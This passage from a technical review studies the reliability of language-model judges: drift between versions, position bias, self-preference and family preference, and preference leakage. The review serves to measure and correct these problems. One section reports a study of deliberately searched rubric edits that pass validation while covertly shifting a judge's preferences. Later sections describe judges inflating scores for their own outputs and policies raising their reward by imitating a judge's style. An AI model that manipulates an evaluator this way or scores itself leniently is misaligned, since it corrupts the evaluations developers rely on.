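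Zhang and Yang tested this account on 348 machine-learning research proposals that human reviewers had already assessed. They used three pairs of neighbouring versions of downloadable models, with the weights fixed by hash. Both versions in each pair scored the proposals under the same prompt and decoding settings. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, including some chosen for clear flaws and some chosen for having none, and the rest formed a wider pool. The table gives the average shifts, measured in standard deviations.

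| New judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | Moved origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | Lost resolution |

Gemma's small average shift on the pool is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its scores moved a lot in both directions. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers liked least and 0.43 more lenient on the third they liked best. It was also a better judge, matching reviewers' ratings of soundness more closely than the other five models did. A developer might reasonably want to adopt it, but could not compare its scores directly with the old version's.

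The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its explanations were still specific to each proposal, and it listed more defects in flawed anchors than in clean ones, but these differences hardly affected its scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same model gave varied scores when it reviewed code. How finely a model's scores distinguish between items therefore depends on the prompt and the task as well as the weights. If a pipeline had used the proposal scores to select the top 30%, 59% of its picks would have changed.

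Part of that turnover is noise, because the old Mistral scored inconsistently. Zhang and Yang measured this noise by having every judge score the pool twice. Changing versions produced more turnover than rerunning the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. On the anchors, two hosted pairs also differed in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's more capable v4-pro was 0.42 more lenient than v4-flash. The gaps between the Qwen versions and between the Gemma versions barely narrowed when Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same background facts, so the gaps did not arise simply because one version knew more about the proposals.

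### A 200-call audit

Zhang and Yang propose a test for developers who have to change judges. The old and new versions score a few dozen anchors, including known good and bad examples, in about 200 calls. Developers should not use the new judge if more than half of its scores fall on one value or if it barely separates the good examples from the bad. If the two judges' rankings of the anchors differ by more than the noise between repeated runs, developers should rescore their old outputs or stay with the old judge. If the ranking holds but more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change, they should calibrate by fitting a formula that converts old scores to the new scale.

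Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing data from the three downloadable pairs, so success on those pairs proves little. They then applied the fixed thresholds to the two hosted pairs, and both times the audit correctly identified a working judge that needed calibration. For GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of accept decisions among the anchors but 33% in the pool, so the anchors understated the problem. Calibration lowered the pool figure to 19%.

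### Twelve judges scoring the same essays

Sunkavalli tested AI judges with the methods that exam boards use to check human markers. Twelve judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were English essays. Every judge used the same rubric and ran at a temperature of 0.7. The study took about 110,000 calls and cost roughly $460.

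On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would learn nothing about its severity. The human scores came from online marking services and contain errors, but the gaps between judges do not depend on those scores.

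Two trained people had marked each English essay, and their average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two people, but after Sunkavalli allowed for that, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

The study included five version changes, and all five shifted severity by more than chance could explain. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. They fell by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Agreement with human scores also changed in at least four of the five cases, though Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. Because these judges were all hosted, changes in the serving software as well as the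 weights could have caused the shifts.

A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would have seen its pupils' average score drop by 133 points with no change in their writing. A team that made the same switch while training a model could wrongly conclude that its policy was getting worse.

### What calibration repaired

Sunkavalli then tested several remedies, added after the registered study. The simplest was to have people score a sample of essays, work out the judge's average error, and subtract it from every later score. Without any correction, the judges' typical error on other essays was 191 points. A sample of ten essays lowered it to 167, and 100 essays lowered it to 160. Fitting a straight line did about as well, at 154, while a more flexible method did worse, at 178, because it fitted quirks of the sample.

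Calibration removed most of the average error but not the disagreements about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under those of Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges. Calibration on 100 essays cut that to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

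A single correction also works only if a judge is equally harsh on good and bad work. Compared with human markers, the judges were harsher on better essays in two of the four sets of English essays, and harsher on worse essays in one.

Calibration worked much better at making scores from two versions of a judge comparable. Sunkavalli simulated the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 with a separate correction for each version, based on 100 essays. The false decline of 133 points shrank to 0.1 on average, and a single attempt would usually land within 13 points of the truth. That may be accurate enough for tracking an average over time. Rescoring the same 20 essays was also usually enough to reveal four of the five shifts, though the smallest needed about 100.

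Scoring the same essay repeatedly made the average score more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the twelve judges met the study's standard for consistency with a single score, and the other three needed two. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge had larger errors than a second trained human rater.

The last remedy was for judges that score several criteria at once, where an overall impression can affect every sub-score. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved this effect. Switching to separate calls would also create a new judge, so developers should decide whether to score criteria together or separately before they freeze the judge.

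### Editing the rubric

Developers often revise a rubric when they notice that a judge has misread a criterion, then check the new wording on a benchmark of human-labelled examples. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a revised rubric can pass this check and still change the judge's preferences on other kinds of prompt. They call this rubric-induced preference drift.

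In the most extreme case, Qwen3-14B, with its weights fixed, had to pick the less harmful of two answers. The edited rubric raised its agreement with human labels on the benchmark from 68.6% to 70.6%, but on a different dataset agreement fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, a loss of 27.9 percentage points. The largest loss on helpfulness was 9.5 points.

These are worst cases, because Ding and colleagues searched for edits that would pass the check but do damage elsewhere. When they optimised the rubric only for the benchmark, as an ordinary developer might, the effect on the other datasets ranged from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 4.7. Even that much smaller loss is enough to distort a comparison between months.

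In blind comparisons, people and AI models tended to prefer the damaging rubrics to the originals. Checking the edits against a second benchmark reduced the loss on three of the four datasets but did not reduce the 27.9-point loss on the fourth. The altered preferences also carried over into training. According to a separate AI judge, policies trained on labels from the edited rubrics won only about 40% of comparisons against policies trained with the original ones.

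Changing a judge's prompt can change its ratings even when the criteria stay the same. Yagubyan found that an equivalent wording of the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity shifted by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

Editing a judge's rubric makes it a new judge, even if its benchmark accuracy has not changed, so developers need to rescore the saved outputs before comparing scores from different months.

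### Stable scores and accurate scores

A judge will give the same input the same score months later if its weights, prompt, decoding settings, software and hardware all stay the same and its arithmetic does not depend on server load. This follows from how the computation works; none of these studies tested it by rerunning a judge after six months with all of these fixed. Users of hosted judges can only approximate these conditions because they cannot check every part of the system.

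Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, make a similar argument for AI judges at the software company Salesforce, but they call this consistency "a stability property, not an accuracy property". In one test, they distorted eight recordings of phone conversations by clipping the loudest parts. Human raters lowered their scores for audio clarity on all eight, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its score on none. If Salesforce froze that judge, it would probably keep missing the same fault every month.

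Likewise, a pinned copy of the harshest essay judge would keep marking those essays 189 points too low. A fully pinned judge does not drift on identical inputs, but this consistency is not evidence that its scores are correct.

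## How does the order of the answers sway a judge?

A judge comparing two answers may prefer one because of where it appears in the prompt. This is called position bias, and freezing the judge does not remove it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21, even though it gave the most repeatable verdicts of the judges they reran, scoring 0.992 out of 1.

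### Measuring position bias

The usual test is to run each pair twice, swapping the answers, and count how often the judge picks the same position both times. A judge that goes by content should pick the same answer both times, and so a different position each time. Lee and colleagues ran this test on summaries before using PaLM 2 to label data for RLAIF. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, Small for 21% and Extra-Small for 56%. In those pairs, Large chose the first position 94% of the time, while Small and Extra-Small chose the second 91% and 99% of the time.

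An unbiased judge can also pick the same position twice by chance. If it samples its verdicts and has a 55% chance of choosing the better answer in either order, it will do this on about half of all pairs (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). But chance flips split evenly between the two positions, so flips that nearly all favour one position, as PaLM 2's did, point to bias. Rerunning the judge without swapping the answers also helps distinguish bias from chance. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found that GPT-4 repeated its most common verdict 97% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but chose the same answer after a swap only 82% of the time.

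A second measure, used by Norman and colleagues, is how far the first position's overall win rate lies from 50%. It captures a judge's net lean towards one position but misses flips that cancel out. A judge that favours the first position on half its tasks and the second on the rest would score zero.

A third approach is to show the judge two identical answers. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, did this with five judges, found a lean of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. But this test is too easy, because a judge that may declare a tie only has to notice that the answers match. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, found that Qwen3.5-9B called a tie on 99.6% of identical pairs, yet leaned towards the second position when the answers differed. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023),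 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, also found that their judges always called identical answers a tie, but when the two answers were separate samples from one model, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time.

### Recent judges

Position bias has fallen in the best judges but has not disappeared. On MT-Bench, the win rate of the answer shown first was within 0.4 percentage points of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It was 8.3 points away for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so the figures may differ for judges that reason before judging.

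The effect of answer order depends on the task as much as on the model. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that researchers still use as a judge, went from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs of long outputs. A developer who measures a judge's position bias on short chat answers therefore cannot assume the same figure for long reports.

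### Why close answers flip

A simple formula shows why a fixed bias changes more verdicts when the answers are close. Let $\Delta$ be the quality gap between answers A and B as the judge perceives it, and let $\beta$ be the position effect, which is positive if the judge favours the first position. Then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \begin{cases} \sigma(\Delta + \beta) & \text{when A is first} \\ \sigma(\Delta - \beta) & \text{when A is second} \end{cases}$$

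With a position effect of $\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 2, A's chance of winning is 0.92 in first position and 0.82 in second, so A is the likely winner either way. With a gap of 0.2, the chances are 0.67 and 0.43, so the likely winner depends on the order. At a temperature of zero, swapping the order changes the judge's choice on every pair whose gap is smaller than the position effect.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of this model to three judges comparing summaries. Converted to the scale used here, $\beta$ was about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so all three favoured the second position. With a position effect of −4.7, the second of two equally good summaries would win 99% of the time. But Norman and colleagues measured a lean of only 4.1 points for the same Claude model on MT-Bench, so the position effect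 evidently depends on the combination of judge, prompt and task.

The answers that a judge compares may also become more alike during training, especially if developers compare each version of the policy with the one before. Suppose the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. A temperature-zero judge with $\beta = 0.5$ flips on about 20% of pairs. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5, the judge flips on about 68% with the same $\beta$, so a rising flip rate is not evidence that the judge has drifted.

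A fixed order can also create the appearance of progress. If developers always put the new version's answer first, a policy that has not improved will seem to beat its predecessor in 62% of comparisons every month, because $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$.

### Evidence on the quality gap

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from GPT-3.5 with those of three other models. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 67.5% of pairs when the opponent was the closely matched Claude-v1, and for 98.8% when it was the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

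Shi and colleagues found the same relationship across 15 judges and two benchmarks, but part of it follows from their method. They estimated the gap between two models from the judges' own verdicts and counted each flip as a tie, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If 40% of verdicts flip, the win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, however unequal the models are. So frequent flips make the gap look small, as well as resulting from a small gap.

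In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) avoided this problem by taking the gaps from human ratings. They had six judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, using 200 of each. For the readability task, the table shows how often each judge kept its verdict after a swap, in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest. The last two columns show how often the judge favoured the first position when its verdict changed.

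| Judge | Kept verdict, close pairs | Kept verdict, far pairs | Flips favouring first, readability | Flips favouring first, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |

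Every judge was steadier on the far pairs, as the formula predicts. Four of the six favoured the first position on one task and the second on the other, so a correction fitted on readability would have made their essay verdicts worse. The remaining flips on far pairs probably have a different cause. Brocai and Becker suggest that the judge treats some texts as close that people rank far apart. That would be an error in $\Delta$, which swapping the order of the answers cannot fix.

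Brocai and Becker also argue that flips on close pairs do little harm, because putting two nearly equal texts in the wrong order hardly changes a ranking. When the order was swapped, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all readability pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two judges' rankings correlated about equally well with the human one (0.68 and 0.69). This is a good reason not to reject a judge for its overall flip rate. The argument is weaker for training, where the judge often chooses between two answers from the same policy and most of the pairs may be close. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when the compared systems are closely matched. Their rankings also used both orders, which cancelled much of the bias.

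### Averaging both orders

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, nearly cancels a mild bias. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the average of 0.67 and 0.43 is 0.55, almost exactly what an unbiased judge would give. This method requires a second call for every pair.

Averaging over the two orders works less well when the bias is strong. With a gap of 2 and a position effect of −4.7, the better answer's chance of winning is 0.06 in first position and 0.999 in second. The average of 0.53 still favours the better answer, but only slightly, whereas an unbiased judge would give 0.88.

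Averaging the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, avoids this loss. In the same example, the log-odds are −2.7 and 6.7, and their average is 2, the true gap. Half the difference between them is the position effect. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that, in this model, two orders are enough to separate the gap from the position effect, but one is not. A single log-odds of 0.7 could come from a gap of 0.7 and no position effect, or from a gap of 0.2 and a position effect of 0.5. But the method needs the judge's probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not supply. It also assumes that the position effect is the same size in both orders.

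### Counting only consistent verdicts

When only the verdicts are available, developers can count a win if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise. Zheng and colleagues recommended this as the conservative option, and it remains common. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, applies it to verdicts from GPT-5.1.

This rule also doubles the number of calls, and it gives no verdict on many close pairs. A temperature-zero judge with $\beta = 0.5$ would call every pair with a gap of 0.2 a tie, even though it assigns a slightly higher probability to the better answer. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's results were ties under this rule. Claude's agreement with human labels hardly changed, while agreement for the other four judges rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

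On LLMBar, where each pair has one clearly better answer and one superficially attractive one, the rule lowered all five judges' agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of this drop comes from the scoring. A tie is always wrong on this benchmark, but when a judge flips, one of its two verdicts is right, so a single call in a random order would be right half the time on those pairs. Soumik reduced the problem with a prompt that made the judge reason and score five criteria before giving a verdict. On MT-Bench, this prompt cut Claude's ties to 12.5% and, together with the swap, raised its agreement from 58.0% to 69.5%.

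Some developers discard the inconsistent pairs instead. Shi and colleagues warn that this can leave too little data. Discarding pairs also exaggerates the difference between the answers. In the example with a gap of 0.2, if the judge samples its verdicts independently, the better answer wins 60% of the remaining pairs, compared with 55% for an unbiased judge. Counting inconsistent pairs as ties, worth half a win each, avoids this and gives the same expected score as averaging the two probabilities.

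### Randomising the order

Developers can also make one call per pair and choose the order at random. This turns the position effect into noise and gives the same expected result as averaging both orders, with half the calls. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the order makes each label about 0.12 too high or too low, but the average over 400 such pairs would typically be off by 0.006. Individual labels keep their errors, so randomising suits win rates and large training sets better than decisions about single answers. Reusing the original orders when rescoring an anchor set keeps a new random draw from adding noise to the comparison between months.

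Gondara and colleagues had judges select training examples by comparing every pair of candidate answers once, always in the order the dataset listed them. That order was almost unrelated to quality, but the judges still favored certain positions. Among prompts with four candidates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time and Nemotron 3 Nano chose the first-listed one 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect. Models trained on DeepSeek's skewed selections were not reliably worse than models trained on its other selections, but the experiment would probably not have detected a difference smaller than three to five percentage points.

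### Scoring answers singly

If the judge sees one answer at a time, as in direct RLAIF, there is no order to influence it. This also takes fewer calls for large groups. Four answers need four calls, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve. Zheng and colleagues noted that single scores can miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal, and that they are likely to shift more than comparisons if the judge model changes. Freezing the judge prevents shifts of that kind.

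Scoring each answer can produce ties, which can leave the policy without a training signal. When Gondara and colleagues' three judges scored answers from 1 to 5, two or more answers shared the top score for 60% to 66% of prompts. A scale from 0 to 100 lowered that only to between 40% and 47%, because the judges mostly used multiples of five. The 0 to 100 scores still identified the answers that GPT-4 had rated highest more often than the comparisons did, partly because position bias affected the comparisons. The judges gave only their single most likely score. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, would break most of the ties.

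## Do judges favour their own writing?

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for the outputs of related models, such as a smaller version of itself. Shuffling the order of two answers cancels position bias but neither of these biases. Both matter here because the policy often comes from the same developer as the judge, and sometimes starts from the same checkpoint.

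A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so the choice doesn't show bias by itself. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, on maths, general knowledge and coding questions with known solutions. The models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, but they were also more accurate judges. When only one of the two answers to a maths question was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time.

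### Three measurements

The simplest measures of self-preference are how much higher a judge scores its own answers than other models' answers, and how often it picks its own. Both mix bias with real differences in quality. Suppose a judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is the true quality gap and $b$ is the self-preference. It would pick its own answer 73% of the time if its answers were better and it had no bias ($\delta = 1$, $b = 0$), or if the answers were equally good and it had a strong bias ($\delta = 0$, $b = 1$).

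Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract a "gold" judgment, which estimates the win rate the answers deserve. The result is the DBG score, averaged over all prompts:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

In the example, it is zero in the first case and 23 percentage points in the second. The gold judgments came from a vote of three other models, which agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs. The correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B's, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. That gap looks like a small bias in at least one of the judges, but the gold win rate was 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers.

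The DBG score still depends on how close the two answers are in quality. A self-preference of $b = 0.5$ adds 12 points when the answers are equally good, but only 2 when $\delta = 3$. Guessing can also look like self-preference. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers a 50% win rate, so if they deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points. The smallest model that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14B version scored 2.1. They conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but part of the difference may be because the small model can't judge.

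A third measure uses only cases where the judge's own answer is objectively wrong and the other is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues call preferring the wrong answer "harmful" self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% in general knowledge. These figures are compatible with the 96.6% above because the model was rarely wrong when its opponent was right. The larger models tended to do worse on this measure.

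### How much of it is real?

A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Write $s(a, r)$ for the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over the better answer $r$. Self-preference is then only the excess:

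$$s(\text{own wrong answer}, r) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer}, r)$$

On the general knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 points more than it gave another model's wrong answers. It was bad at spotting wrong answers in general. GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to vote for its own news summary when it was the weaker one than for another model's weaker summary.

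Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 pairs from reproductions of four earlier studies. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. But in some cases a large self-preference remained. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to the general knowledge questions a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.3-70B the difference was 23.3 points. Bigger models again tended to have more self-preference left after the control. The control could also subtract some family preference if the substitute answer came from a model related to the judge.

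Later work finds that some newer judges clearly favour their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether outputs met individual criteria, many of which a program could check. They counted how often each judge passed an output on a criterion it had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the average rate for unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 passed 38.0% of the tests its own outputs had failed and 1.9% of those failed by other model families, a ratio of about 20.

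GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its errors may be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Roytburg and colleagues used a similar control, but here most of the effect remained. Qwen 3 235B, by contrast, had a ratio of 0.83 on the same benchmark, and two Llama models were harsher on their own medical answers than on other models'. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few were statistically distinguishable from 1.

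Another approach is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers. Every model favoured its own answer, placing it 1.22 positions higher on average than the other seven judges did. Part of that gap arises because each of the other judges, by moving its own answer up, pushed competing answers down a little. If all eight raised their own answers equally, they did so by about 1.07 positions. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was about half as large.

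This method has a weakness too, because the other judges' average can be wrong. A model that favours caution will tend to write cautious answers and rank them highly. That is a bias only if the model gives more weight to caution than the intended standard does.

### Family preference

The usual way to measure family preference makes strong models look biased because it doesn't account for the quality of their answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 comparisons from judges in four model families, with no judge rating its own outputs. Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst. A Qwen judge supported Qwen answers far more than other families' answers, while a Yi judge supported Yi answers about as much as the rest.

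Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620, where 0.5 is an even record, and the other three judges gave them 0.544. For Yi the figures were 0.497 and 0.421, so both judges rated their own family 7.6 percentage points higher than the other judges did. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs.

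Not every panel of judges shows this bias. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge marked its own family's smaller model down by 2.8%. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong family pattern among its judges. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents more generously than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. The two judges' rankings still agreed closely. With only two judges, the comparison can't show whether Claude rated Claude agents too high or GPT-5.5 rated them too low.

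The evidence suggests that judges do favour their own writing, but to very different degrees. For many the effect is much smaller than early measurements indicated, and for a few it is very large. The sceptical result also affects which judge developers should choose. If a judge accepts wrong answers no matter who wrote them, the reward is just as wrong as it would be under self-preference, but developers need a judge that is better at the task, and switching to one from another family will not help.

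### Why would a judge favour its own text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that judges like text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each of the text's $n$ tokens, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the judge was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own outputs.

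Wataoka and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena to compare judges with people. Of eight judges, GPT-4 had the largest bias towards its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, and 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, most also treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same, as expected if low perplexity explains the bias. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4 because they could not obtain its perplexities.

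Awuni and colleagues' data support part of this account. Text from the judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61% but remained significant. They describe the fall as a correlation, since predictable text may also differ in other ways.

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference can persist among highly predictable texts. For each of nine open judges, they examined the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. The ratio was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for medical answers, but 0.94 for simple instructions. Perplexity alone probably doesn't explain the result for code. However, a quarter of all outputs is a wide band, and a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable within it.

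Much of the familiarity seems to come from wording. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed wording altogether. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then scored the anonymous selections. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, against 10% by chance. But the judges showed no overall self-preference once the researchers had controlled for the quality of the selections and the judges' severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

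Judges might also recognise their own work. Pombal and colleagues asked each open judge whether it had written a given output. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge claimed as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not claim. This suggests that recognition increases self-preference, but the causation could run the other way, because a judge may be more likely to claim code that it rates highly.

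Telling judges that they wrote something raises the scores they give it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The true author made no detectable difference to the scores.

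Shared training data can spread a preference beyond one model family. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that the two companies had trained on their own data. Training on the same data probably made the two models' answers more alike, so the other model's answers were nearly as familiar to each judge as its own.

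GPT-5 may favour its own code for a simpler reason. A model that misreads a problem when it writes a program may misread it again when it checks the program. Results for GPT-5's open-weight relative, gpt-oss-120B, fit this explanation. It was 6 times as likely to pass its own failed code, and 9 times as likely to pass its family's, as it was to pass failed code from unrelated models. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, but if it is right, self-preference would be hard to remove by changing an answer's style.

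### Effects on training

Self-preference can affect training less than leaderboards. If the judge adds the same bonus to everything the policy writes, the ranking of the policy's own answers stays the same. But the bonus distorts comparisons with other models, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the policy had overtaken a rival.

If judges reward familiarity, however, the bonus varies from one answer to the next. Suppose the judge's score is

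$$s = q + c f$$

where $q$ is quality, $f$ is the average log-probability that the judge assigns to the answer's tokens, and $c$ is how much familiarity counts. Ideal optimisation then multiplies the odds of the more familiar of two equally good answers by $\exp(c\,\Delta f/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If $\Delta f$ is 0.69, the gap that Awuni and colleagues measured between a judge's own family and the others, and both $c$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1, the odds double. The value of $c$ is invented, and it may well be smaller in practice.

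A policy from another family could therefore raise its score by imitating the judge's style. A policy that starts from the judge's checkpoint already writes in that style, so it has less to gain and might lose some of the bonus as it changes. Both predictions are inferences from the formula. Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which a policy improved under a frozen copy of itself, shows only that any such effect doesn't always stop a policy from learning.

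The closest training experiments concern preference leakage. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the inflated scores that a model can receive when its training data came from the judge, another model in the judge's family, or a model that either of them was trained from. The trained model itself need not be related to the judge.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student 60% and the other gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and the first judge's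 rate is 20% higher than that average. The table averages the results over two benchmarks.

| Judges compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

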